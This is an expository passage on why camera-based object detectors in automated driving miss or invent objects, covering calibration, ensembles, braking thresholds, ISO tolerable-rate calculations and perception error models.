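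Deliberately collecting difficult scenes helps only up to a point. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand nine-second scenarios chosen mainly for being unusual, yet 88 per cent of them were still in daylight.

### New light and weather

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Mahin and colleagues measured its effect by testing their daytime detectors on images from a second collection, taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over the object classes.

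Fog lowered the score by at most 3 per cent. Snow lowered it by 16 to 24 per cent, rain by 19 to 35 per cent, and night by 50 to 63 per cent, depending on the detector. At night, the score fell by 22 to 34 per cent for cars, 35 to 49 per cent for people and 77 to 88 per cent for buses.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the result for buses to their dependence on light and contrast. But buses were also the rarest class in training, and the night images contained only 57 of them, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The test also included no clear daytime images from the second collection, so part of each loss may come from different cameras and streets. Fog may have seemed harmless because the foggy images showed easier scenes.

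These figures indicate how much performance a detector can lose when its training data leave out a whole condition. They are not estimates for production cars at night, since no car maker would train a detector only in clear daylight, but training data can still leave out conditions less obvious than darkness.

### Small and partly hidden objects

A distant object covers few pixels in the image. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 34 pixels tall at 50 metres and 17 at 100 metres. A typical network then summarises the image in cells at least 8 pixels wide, so the more distant person is about two cells tall. A car at 100 km/h needs much of that 100 metres to stop, so the detector has to find the person while the image still shows little detail.

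An obstruction in front of the object also leaves fewer pixels showing it, and can hide the part that distinguishes one class from another. Fraunhofer's article suggests restricting a pedestrian detector to conditions in which it works well enough, for example when the person is between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. Engineers can use these limits to define what they claim for the detector, but a child stepping out from behind a parked van can fall outside them. The rest of the system has to cover such cases, for instance by driving more slowly or using another sensor.

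### Misleading cues

Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the correct label, even one unrelated to what the object is. If nearly every car in the night-time training images has its tail lights on, the network may rely on pairs of red lights to recognize cars, and may therefore miss an unlit car. Testing will not reveal the problem if the test images share this pattern.

Mahin and colleagues cite Geirhos and others, who found that networks rely heavily on texture and cope better with new conditions when trained to use shape. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation consistent with this finding, in which the researchers changed the contrast, texture and colour of a stop sign in clear weather. As the simulated car approached, the average confidence of five detectors fell from about 0.65 at 35 metres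 to about 0.15 at 32 metres, although the sign was getting larger in the image. The researchers altered the sign deliberately, as an attacker might, so the result does not show how often ordinary dirt or fading has such an effect.

### Objects that are not on the list

A detector's classes are fixed before training, and everything else in the training images counts as background. If armchairs are not among those classes, ignoring one that has fallen off a lorry is correct by the standards of the detector's training.

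The detector may also force the object into a known class. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes both outcomes, a miss or an overconfident familiar label. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives examples of the second from an ordinary Faster R-CNN, which put familiar labels on objects it had never seen in training. A wrong label is often less harmful than a miss, since a car that brakes for an armchair labelled "motorcycle" still avoids it. But the tracker would then predict that the armchair will move like a motorcycle.

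### Wrong and missing labels

People draw and label the boxes in training images, and they overlook some objects. If they leave out a parked car, the car counts as background, and training penalises the network for detecting it.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four widely used datasets, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a driving dataset, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 per cent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Part of the increase comes from regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately marked "don't care". In Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the number rose by only 5 per cent. In all four datasets, at most 2.6 per cent of objects had the wrong class.

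Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. The missing labels in KITTI equal 57 per cent of the original number of labels, but 2.4 per cent when the count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to the annotators. Label errors thus make distant objects harder to detect, but probably explain few misses of large cars nearby.

Missing labels also distort test results, because a correct detection of an unlabelled car counts as a false one. YOLOv8, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones, presumably because it had learned to ignore objects that KITTI's annotators left unlabelled. Some general-purpose detectors not trained on KITTI's labels scored higher against the new labels, because many of their supposed false detections were real objects. Penquitt and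 colleagues found that the ranking of detectors mostly stayed the same, so incomplete labels affect comparisons between detectors less than estimates of how many objects each one misses.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Many classifiers compute their scores with the softmax function. The network gives each class a raw number *z*, and the score of class *i* is

*s*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

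where the sum runs over all classes *j*. If the raw numbers for car, pedestrian and background are 4, 1 and 0, the score for "car" is 0.94. If training had made all three numbers twice as large, the score would be 0.997, with the classes in the same order. The scores always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities must, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the network is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) makes this point and gives the example of a vehicle classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

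A detector is **calibrated** if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 detections scoring 0.8 are correct. If only 55 are correct in night scenes, the detector is overconfident at night, and a tracker that treats the score as a probability will overestimate how likely the object is to exist.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the detections into bins by score and compute

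ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of detections in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of detections, *a*ₘ is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and *c*ₘ is the average score in the bin. If 100 detections score 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, and another 100 score 0.6 and 60 of them are correct, the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

If 800 detections that score 0.02 are added, and 16 of them are right, the ECE falls to 0.02, although the confident detections are as unreliable as before. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies the large number of low-scoring detections as a weakness of the measure for detectors. It also reports that neural detectors are poorly calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

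The weather experiment shows the limits of ECE. The three YOLO detectors had an ECE of about 0.02 or less in every condition, including at night, when their detection scores fell by more than half. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to as much as 0.28, and that of DETR, a newer design, rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Low-scoring detections may partly explain the YOLO result. More importantly, calibration concerns only the objects a detector reports, so a missed car has no score to assess. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) calls this a major gap in safety research, because a planner needs to know how likely the road ahead is to be clear.

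The confidence score also gives little information about whether the box is in the right place. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection* describes a KITTI experiment in which a detector also estimated the error in its box coordinates. That estimate tracked the true accuracy of the boxes better than the confidence score did. For a single-camera system, which may infer distance from where a box touches the road, a misplaced box can matter as much as a wrong class.

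### Recalibrating the scores

The easiest remedy is to correct the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by a constant *T*, which engineers choose so that the scores match the accuracy on a set of labelled images. With *T* = 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "car" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes does not change, so the method cannot change a classification from "background" to "car".

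Correcting a detector's confidence scores with a single constant works only for conditions like those in the labelled images used to choose it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a change in conditions can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. A single constant cannot correct overconfidence in some detections and underconfidence in others, and without labelled images from the new conditions, engineers do not know which constant to choose.

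*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment on street scenes with added fog. Recalibration improved the detector's scores, but the fog still made the detector less accurate at locating objects. The paper also covers an experiment that used score thresholds set on familiar images. On images from a different collection, the detector erred mainly by missing objects. A threshold set this way therefore does not guarantee a particular miss rate once conditions change.

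### Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

A more ambitious approach estimates the network's own uncertainty. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds. One comes from noise in the data, such as motion blur, and remains no matter how many examples the network is trained on. The other is uncertainty about which model is right, which comes from having too few examples and can be reduced with more data. An unlit car in the dark can cause both kinds.

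An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights *θ*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, given the training data *D*, and averages the predictions of all of them:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

Here *x* is the image and *y* is the answer. Suppose three sets of weights fit the training data equally well but give an object "car" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, and the wide spread suggests that the training data were not enough to determine whether the object is a car.

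Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. One approximation gives every weight a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same network several times with different parts switched off at random. An **ensemble** trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their outputs. At 30 images a second, a car has 33 milliseconds for each image, so ten consecutive runs would have to take about 3 milliseconds each.

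All these methods are also limited because they treat disagreement as the sign of an error. Networks trained on the same images may share the same gap in what they learned and give the same wrong answer. A similar problem arises when a tracker treats three images obscured by the same low sun as independent evidence.

### A stop sign behind a pedestrian

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed such an agreement on a real road. Their ensemble had five detectors, two from the YOLO family and three related to DETR, all trained on COCO. They set any individual score below 0.20 to zero, averaged the five scores and measured disagreement by the standard deviation. They tested whether the average reached 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and a dry road.

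Most of the work was done in a driving simulator, with 972 combinations of weather and obstruction at 30 mph and another 1,056 with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average passed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance of about 26 metres. In clear weather with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average was close to zero at that distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects among the weather settings.

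The researchers then drove a test car towards a real stop sign with a person standing in front of it. A human driver controlled the car throughout, and the detectors received only the camera images.

| | 10 mph | 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 6 m | 19 m |
| Average score on the approach | Above 0.75 from about 28 m | About zero from 39 m to 19 m |
| What happened next | Fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 near 10 m | Rose sharply after 19 m |
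| Last rise above 0.75 | About 7 m | About 13 m |

In the slower test, an average score of 0.15 means at least two of the five detectors had lost the sign completely, because the detectors reported no scores below 0.20. The average stayed low for about three metres, or roughly a second at that speed, which is long enough for a tracker that counts every miss as independent evidence to delete a track. The detectors' scores differed widely during the drop, so the ensemble at least produced a warning.

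In the faster test, all five detectors reported nothing, and the standard deviation was close to zero, just as it would have been on a road without a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues call this a systemic failure. By their formula, braking from 25 mph takes about 8.6 metres, so even a car that detected the sign only at 13 metres could still have stopped if its brakes took full effect within 0.4 seconds.

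The difference cannot be attributed to speed, because the paper describes only one approach at each speed and the person may have hidden a different part of the sign each time. The tests are even weaker evidence about failure rates in production cars, because the detectors were trained on general photographs and worked without a tracker, radar or map. Emergency brakes also respond to vehicles and people rather than stop signs, and the detectors did find the person in the slower test. The method's weakness does carry over to production systems, because agreement among networks with similar training is poor evidence that a road is clear.

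### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard checks whether an input resembles the training data. If it does not, the system can rely less on the detector, slow down or alert the driver. The simplest version flags inputs with low softmax scores, but Henne and colleagues note that standard networks often misclassify unfamiliar objects with high confidence. Other methods train the network with examples of outliers or estimate how common each kind of input is.

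Out-of-distribution detection methods can find objects that are not in a network's list of classes. The method in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) detected armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in lidar data. The paper also shows two earlier methods flagging ordinary tree trunks in a forest as anomalies.

False alarms of this kind limit what a car can do with the warning. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one image in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Engineers can raise its threshold, but must then test the new threshold in each condition where the car will drive. The monitor may also flag an unfamiliar object that calls for no action, such as a strange sculpture beside the road, and miss a danger that closely resembles the training data, such as the unlit car across the lane.

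### Vision-language models on difficult scenes

Fewer things should be unfamiliar to a network trained on far more varied images. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea by comparing ten vision-language models with two specialised detectors, the long-established YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. Vision-language models are general-purpose systems that take images and text and answer in text.

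The test images came from PeSOTIF, a dataset of 1,126 road scenes chosen because they are likely to cause errors even when the system has no fault. One part covers the environment, including natural conditions such as rain and snow and effects added by hand, such as artificial glare. The other covers objects, including common vehicles and unusual objects such as overturned trucks.

The researchers shrank each image to fit within 800 by 600 pixels, drew rulers along the top and left edges, and asked the models to list the objects with their coordinates. Google's Gemini 3 had the highest mean average precision, 0.695, ahead of both specialised detectors. Under natural rain, snow and poor light, the leading models found over 25 per cent more of the objects than YOLOv5. RT-DETRv4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3, 0.420 to 0.407, on a stricter measure that also depends on how tightly the boxes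 fit. YOLOv5 had the highest precision on the effects added by hand.

Much of the success depended on the rulers. Without them, Gemini 3's score fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 outperformed every vision-language model on every measure. The models could evidently recognise many objects that they could not locate accurately, and automatic braking also depends on accurate location.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are too slow to detect objects in real time and suggest using them as a second check on difficult scenes. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. PeSOTIF had been public for some time, so some of its images may have been in the models' training data. The comparison includes no car maker's detector and uses single images without tracking. It does show that the detector, not the camera, causes some of the misses in these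 scenes, because the image contained the information needed to find the object.

### Rating the limitations

Pavlitska and colleagues try to rank the weaknesses of neural networks by the risk they create. They examine poor generalisation to new situations, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs, and lack of robustness, meaning small changes to the input can alter the result. They assess each weakness using the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 and the corresponding analysis for deliberate attacks in ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard.

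Poor generalisation and lack of robustness rank as the most serious limitations for both accidents and attacks. The same gap in the training data can cause an accident by chance or be exploited by an attacker, for example with a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. Implausible outputs rank lower for accidents, partly because a driver may be able to regain control after the car reacts to a false obstacle.

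The paper contains no measurements. Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and say they used neither accident data nor a wider panel of experts. They also apply ISO 26262's method to errors that mostly occur without a fault, a use the standard was not written for.

Their ratings assume cars at Levels 3 and 4, with cameras as the only sensors. At Level 2 an analyst might rate the same miss as easier to control, which could lower the ASIL. That reduction is doubtful for a missed object, because the driver has to notice the stopped car without a warning, realise the system will not brake, and react in the time left. Production systems also differ in how they use the detector's output, and some newer ones replace the list of objects with a network that outputs a driving path directly.

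## How recognition errors lead to missed or unneeded braking

A recognition error is dangerous mainly when it persists, when it delays recognition until there is little room left to brake, or when it concerns an object in the car's path. The tracker bridges most short gaps in detection, and the car would not hit most of the objects around it anyway. A detector that misses a stopped car in one image out of ten therefore does not make the system fail to brake one time in ten.

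### Which errors reach the brakes

ISO (2019) gives an example in which emergency braking depends on three quantities: the probability that an object exists, the probability that the car will collide with it, and the time left before the collision. The system brakes only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds and the time is below its limit. A recognition error therefore affects braking only if it moves one of these quantities across its threshold. At 50 km/h, a stopped car 150 metres ahead is almost 11 seconds away, so missing it for one second does no harm. A falsely detected object on the pavement may have a high existence probability, but the system does not brake if the car is not heading towards it.

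Many designs also brake only if the predicted danger persists. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, simulated a deliberately simple emergency braking system that acts only after predicting a collision continuously for more than 0.3 seconds. It then brakes moderately when the collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully when it is less than 0.6 seconds away. At 25 images a second, a ghost object that appears in only five successive images lasts about 0.2 seconds, so it would not trigger braking.

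Errors that last longer do get through. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a ghost that a tracker kept for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of the car, which is too long for any reasonable waiting time to filter out. If the gap stayed at 20 metres, there would still have been no reason for emergency braking, because the car was not getting closer to the ghost. Adaptive cruise control also responds to distance, so it might have slowed the car down.

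Unneeded braking can also occur when the system has the exact position of everything around it. Betschinske and Peters gave their simulated brake positions and speeds from drone recordings of real traffic instead of an object detector's output. The brake never activated in 35,961 km of motorway driving, but it produced 169 activations that they could evaluate in 602 km at intersections. Some may have been justified, but the software predicted movement as if everyone would keep turning and accelerating at their current rates, which drivers at intersections rarely do.

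*BLInD* (2026) predicts many paths the driver might take and triggers the brake only if all of them end in a collision. This avoids unwanted braking when a driver is about to steer around a parked car. But if the driver has not noticed the car and could still steer around it, the brake may not trigger until it is too late to swerve.

### The trade-off between misses and false detections

Suppose the software scores each candidate obstacle and treats it as real if the score exceeds a threshold. A **receiver operating characteristic** (ROC) curve plots the share of real obstacles the system accepts (vertical axis) against the share of harmless candidates it accepts (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. The strictest threshold accepts nothing and lies at the bottom left. Lowering the threshold moves the system up and to the right along the curve, until it accepts everything.

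The table shows points on two such curves. Scores for harmless candidates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for real obstacles have the same spread, with a mean of 3 for an ordinary detector and 4 for a better one.

| Threshold | Harmless candidates accepted | Real obstacles missed | Missed by the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
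| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 84% | 50% |

Harmless candidates are far more common than emergencies. If a car meets 10,000 of them for every emergency, it would brake unnecessarily about 230 times per emergency at a threshold of 2. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces this to about one unneeded activation for every three emergencies, but the ordinary detector then misses most real obstacles.

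Better engineering shifts this curve somewhat but does not remove the trade-off, which is one reason Spanfelner and colleagues expect some errors to remain. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper on preventing road accidents, reports that designers had tuned emergency brakes for an extremely small rate of false activations, accepted more misses in return, and activated the systems only at low speeds, where a false activation is less dangerous. The paper proposes gentler braking that limits how abruptly the deceleration builds up. A false activation would then be less likely to surprise the driver behind, so designers could choose a lower threshold and use the function at higher speeds.

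### How certain the system should be

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *F* be the average harm from braking for nothing, and *L* the average harm that braking prevents if the obstacle is real. Braking does more good than harm if the probability *p* of a real obstacle satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a collision is ten times as harmful as unneeded braking, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 per cent. But *L* counts only the harm that would occur without the system, and drivers avoid most collisions themselves. If the driver would have braked in time in 99 cases out of 100, *L* drops to a tenth of *F* and the threshold rises to 91 per cent, which is consistent with the usual demand for near-certainty before hard braking.

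The threshold for braking should fall again as the obstacle gets closer and the driver still does not react, because the driver becomes less likely to do so. This is one justification for emergency brakes that act late. The rule also requires *p* to be correct, and a tracker overestimates *p* if it treats detections with a shared cause as independent evidence.

### ISO's example of a tolerable rate

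ISO derives a limit on false activations from the danger to the car behind. Its 2019 example is an emergency brake that works between 5 and 80 km/h and brakes at up to 0.9 g, or almost 9 m/s². The system's safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Deceleration may increase by no more than 15 m/s² each second, so a false activation that ends within 340 milliseconds slows the car by about 3 km/h at most.

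For longer activations, the 2022 edition compares the system with human drivers. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by people. Traffic statistics supply the benchmark:

*B* = *M* / *A*

Here *M* is the distance all vehicles drive in a year, *A* is the number of rear-end collisions, and *B* is the average distance between collisions. Developers can add a safety factor and correct for collisions that followed justified braking.

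This comparison is stricter than necessary, because most false activations do not cause a collision. Under an annex, developers may divide the tolerable rate of harm by three probabilities: that someone is in a position to be harmed when the car brakes, that the people involved then cannot prevent the collision, and that the collision is severe enough to count. The 2019 edition estimated the share of activations that end in a collision by simulating pairs of cars travelling at the same speed, with random gaps and reaction times for the following driver.

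Suppose a country's vehicles cover 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million km. A safety factor of 2 makes the target one collision per 10 million km. If another car is following closely in 20 per cent of false activations, and its driver reacts too late in a quarter of those, 5 per cent of all false activations end in a collision. The tolerable rate is then one false activation per 500,000 km.

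A person who drives 12,500 km a year would experience a false activation about once every 40 years. A million cars driven that distance would have 25,000 false activations a year, causing about 1,250 collisions. ISO notes that deciding whether a false activation on the road calls for countermeasures requires a separate judgement, even if the target is met.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the annex treats these probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the system. In the example, ghosts might occur mainly in dense traffic, where reflections are common and other cars follow closely. If a car is close behind in 60 per cent of false activations instead of 20, the tolerable rate falls to one per 1.5 million km. Putze and colleagues add that several kinds of hazardous behaviour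 can cause the same harm, so their risks must be added together. They wrote about higher levels of automation, but both objections also apply to emergency braking.

The criterion also covers only unneeded braking, so a system that never brakes would satisfy it. ISO reasoned in 2019 that the car's users should face no greater risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without the system, and a miss by an emergency brake leaves them no worse off than they would be without it. This reasoning is less convincing if drivers come to rely on the brake. It fails for adaptive cruise control, which can accelerate towards a stopped vehicle that it has failed to recognise, as in the Culver City crash.

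### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Waiting for more images reduces false activations without a stricter threshold, but it uses up braking distance. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 metres. Five more images at 20 images a second take 0.25 seconds, during which the car travels 3.5 metres. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the obstacle hits it at about 27 km/h.

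If the brakes start *t* seconds after the last moment at which the car could have stopped, the impact speed is

*v* = √(2 *a* *v*₀ *t*)

where *v*₀ is the initial speed and *a* the deceleration, assuming that the brakes take full effect at once.

| Delay | Distance used | Impact speed | Share of the original energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 17 km/h | 12% |
| 0.25 s | 3.5 m | 27 km/h | 29% |
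| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 38 km/h | 58% |
| 0.87 s | 12.1 m | 50 km/h | 100% |

Impact energy rises in proportion to the braking delay, but impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds more speed than any later tenth. The same delay leads to a faster impact when the car is travelling faster. At 100 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds leads to an impact at 38 km/h.

Waiting to confirm a detection does no harm if the system has time to spare. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a stopped car 40 metres ahead has almost 1.3 seconds to complete a 0.3-second check before the collision is 1.6 seconds away. But if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a system that brakes fully at once stops the car about 3 metres short, while one that waits 0.3 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. If the system can't carry a detection through a missed image, a single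 miss can restart the check just before it finishes, which raises the impact speed to about 33 km/h.

Stellet calculated how much less effective braking becomes when a car waits for certainty about an object's position and motion. The car in his model has a stereo camera, which measures distance with two lenses, and can brake at 6 m/s². With perfect information, it brakes when avoiding the collision requires exactly that deceleration. With realistic measurement errors, it waits until the probability that this point has been reached is 90 per cent. He weighted the results by how closely drivers follow one another in recorded traffic and by how hard the leading vehicle braked in 111 real accidents.

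With perfect information and a camera range of 40 metres, the brake removed about 95 per cent of the collision energy on average. Measurement errors reduced its average effectiveness by about 20 per cent. The delays were longest when the situation became critical soon after the camera first measured the other car, and they grew with distance because a stereo camera is less accurate further away. These results are optimistic because Stellet assumed the smallest theoretically possible estimation errors and complete certainty that the other car existed. The recorded traffic also contained few fast approaches to stationary vehicles.

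### A trigger learned from fleet data

Designers can partly avoid the trade-off between missed and unneeded braking by making the system better at distinguishing dangerous situations from safe ones. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe how the car maker Li Auto trained a network to decide when to brake, using the recent movements of tracked objects. A "teacher" network labelled a huge number of driving recordings as dangerous or safe, and a "student" network learned from those labels. The teacher sometimes labelled ordinary driving as dangerous, so a simple check rejected its confident danger labels when any collision was more than ten seconds away.

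The researchers tested the results in simulation on 2,000 accidents and 6,000 harmless but misleading scenes. The safety score is roughly the average percentage of speed removed before impact, and an avoided collision counts as 100. The comfort score starts at 100 and falls with the speed lost to unneeded braking.

| Trigger | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Trained only on human labels | 47.9 | 92.7 |
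| Teacher and student, without safeguards | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Teacher and student, with safeguards | 67.8 | 97.7 |

Without safeguards, the method prevented more harm but much more often braked when it didn't need to, which is the usual trade-off. The final version prevented more harm than the hand-written rules, with fewer cases of unnecessary braking.

Li Auto then trained a version on more data and installed it in hundreds of thousands of cars. During the first 10 million km the software only recorded when it would have braked, and company experts judged more than 100 of these activations valid for each false one. With braking switched on, the cars covered over a billion km, and the distance driven per accident was 35 per cent longer than with rules alone. The paper does not give the number of activations, so readers cannot convert the ratio into false activations per kilometre and compare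 it with a target like ISO's. The network depends on the list of tracked objects, so it cannot brake for a car missing from the list.

The ratio also depends on what "valid" means. Betschinske and Peters distinguish definitions based on what users expect, how dangerous the situation was, and whether a collision would otherwise have happened. An activation just before the driver would have braked anyway may be valid under the first two definitions but false under the third. They also warn that people reviewing recordings may approve of braking for a nonexistent object if the scene looks dangerous for some other reason.

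### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

The usual scores for detectors count every object equally. Suppose ten objects surround a car and only one is in its path. A detector that misses only that object finds 90 per cent of the objects, the same share as a detector that misses only a car parked across the street.

Scores for the position of a box have a similar weakness. If a detector places a 4.5-metre-long car one metre too close or one metre too far away, the overlap (IoU) between the estimated and true boxes is 0.64 either way. Placing the car too close makes the system brake slightly early, but if the car is placed too far away, a system that brakes at the last moment hits it at about 14 km/h. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises standard scores for treating such errors alike, and proposes one that checks whether the estimated box covers the side of the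 object facing the assisted vehicle. The researchers compared this score with collision rates in simulated driving.

Other measures give each object a weight. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) bases the weight on the object's distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and the time left before one. If the object in the car's path has a weight of 1 and the other nine have 0.1 each, missing the first lowers the weighted detection rate to 47 per cent, while missing one of the others lowers it only to 95 per cent. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also penalises late detection. In its tests in virtual scenarios, a result with a precision (the share of detections that are correct) of 0.50 had a safety score of 0.47, while one with a precision of 0.43 scored only 0.19. *EPSM* (2025) also counts lane-detection errors, which can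 make a correctly detected car seem to be outside the vehicle's path.

A more direct approach runs the planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the planned paths diverge. This shows how an error affects that planner, but detectors may rank differently with another one. Weighted scores avoid this dependence but rely on the researchers' assumptions about which objects matter. For example, a parked van may get almost no weight even though a child could run out from behind it. Neither the comprehensive metric nor EPSM can guarantee that a vehicle is safe, according to the papers on them.

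### Perception error models

Engineers can add perception errors to a simulation to see how they affect the whole vehicle. A **perception error model** takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and returns a list that the car's sensors and software might have produced, with some objects missing, misplaced or falsely added. The braking software then reacts to the altered list. This takes far less computing than simulating every camera image and radar echo and running the real detector on them.

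A model of recognition errors has to reproduce the patterns in which they occur. Errors depend on where an object is, how large it is and how much of it is hidden, and they persist over time. Suppose a detector misses a car in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five given consecutive images is one in 100,000. If instead each miss has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, with the same overall miss rate, the chance is about 4 per cent. Five images can span 0.25 seconds, and a delay that long can turn a stop into an impact at 27 km/h, so a model with independent errors would make this braking system look much safer than it is.

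One published model of this type takes its error patterns from the Apollo driving software and the public nuScenes recordings. It uses separate hidden Markov models for different areas around the car and degrees of occlusion. In these models, the chance of an error depends on an unobserved state that changes over time. Engineers can also focus a simulation on the error sequences most likely to cause a collision, then correct the result for how rare those sequences are. Searches of this kind have found errors that make the planning software fail even when the recognition output scores well on standard accuracy measures.

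A perception error model can only reproduce patterns in the data used to build it. If the recordings contain no unlit car standing across a lane, the model has no basis for estimating how long the detector would miss one. The recordings must also include reliable data on the true positions of objects. A new version of the detector may make different errors from those in the model. If a model treats camera and radar errors as independent, the simulation will underestimate how often both sensors miss the same object.

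### Networks that output a driving path

Newer systems that go straight from camera images to a driving path use an **end-to-end** network, which may not produce a list of objects. Without a list, if the car drives towards a stopped vehicle, engineers cannot look up whether the network failed to recognise the vehicle or recognised it and chose a bad path. They also cannot calculate miss rates or weighted detection scores, or use an error model that alters object lists. Some networks do output a list, but the path does not necessarily depend on it.

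Engineers can test behaviour by, for example, removing a stopped vehicle from the images and checking whether the planned path changes. *When and How Severely* (2026) adds noise to the images given to end-to-end driving models and sorts the resulting path changes into six bands of severity. Average path error can be misleading, because two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average while one causes mostly mild changes and the other mostly severe ones. The paper also finds that a single noise limit for all situations was too strict in four of the six scenarios tested, and proposes separate limits for use with ISO 21448. The severity bands do not yet have an established link to collisions.

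Another option is to keep a conventional emergency brake alongside the network. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tested this combination in simulation. In 11 scenes, the network caused a collision on its own but achieved a full score with the brake. The car was still at fault in 12 collisions. The brake monitored a 1.3-metre corridor, and in some of these collisions the obstacle entered it only shortly before impact or not at all. With the corridor extended to 2 metres on either side and the edges of obstacles no longer trimmed, the brake would have detected most of these obstacles earlier, but these changes also caused more unneeded braking.

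## Evidence from crashes, recalls and track tests

Most of the public evidence on how production systems fail comes from the United States, where two agencies examine crashes. The NTSB determines probable causes and makes recommendations, while NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall. Both have investigated crashes in which cars drove into lorries, police vehicles and stopped cars, often with no sign that any part had failed. Track tests reproduce some of these failures under controlled conditions. Crash statistics show that emergency braking still prevents many collisions.

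### What US law counts as a defect

The US federal vehicle safety statute defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". An engineer working to ISO 26262 looks only for faults, but under the statute poor performance can also be a defect. If it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and fix them free of charge, even if every part works and the software matches its specification.

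A federal appeals court set the usual test for a vehicle defect in 1975, in a case about truck wheels that broke after owners had overloaded their pickups with camper bodies. Under that test, a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable abuse by owners. ISO 21448 similarly covers foreseeable misuse.

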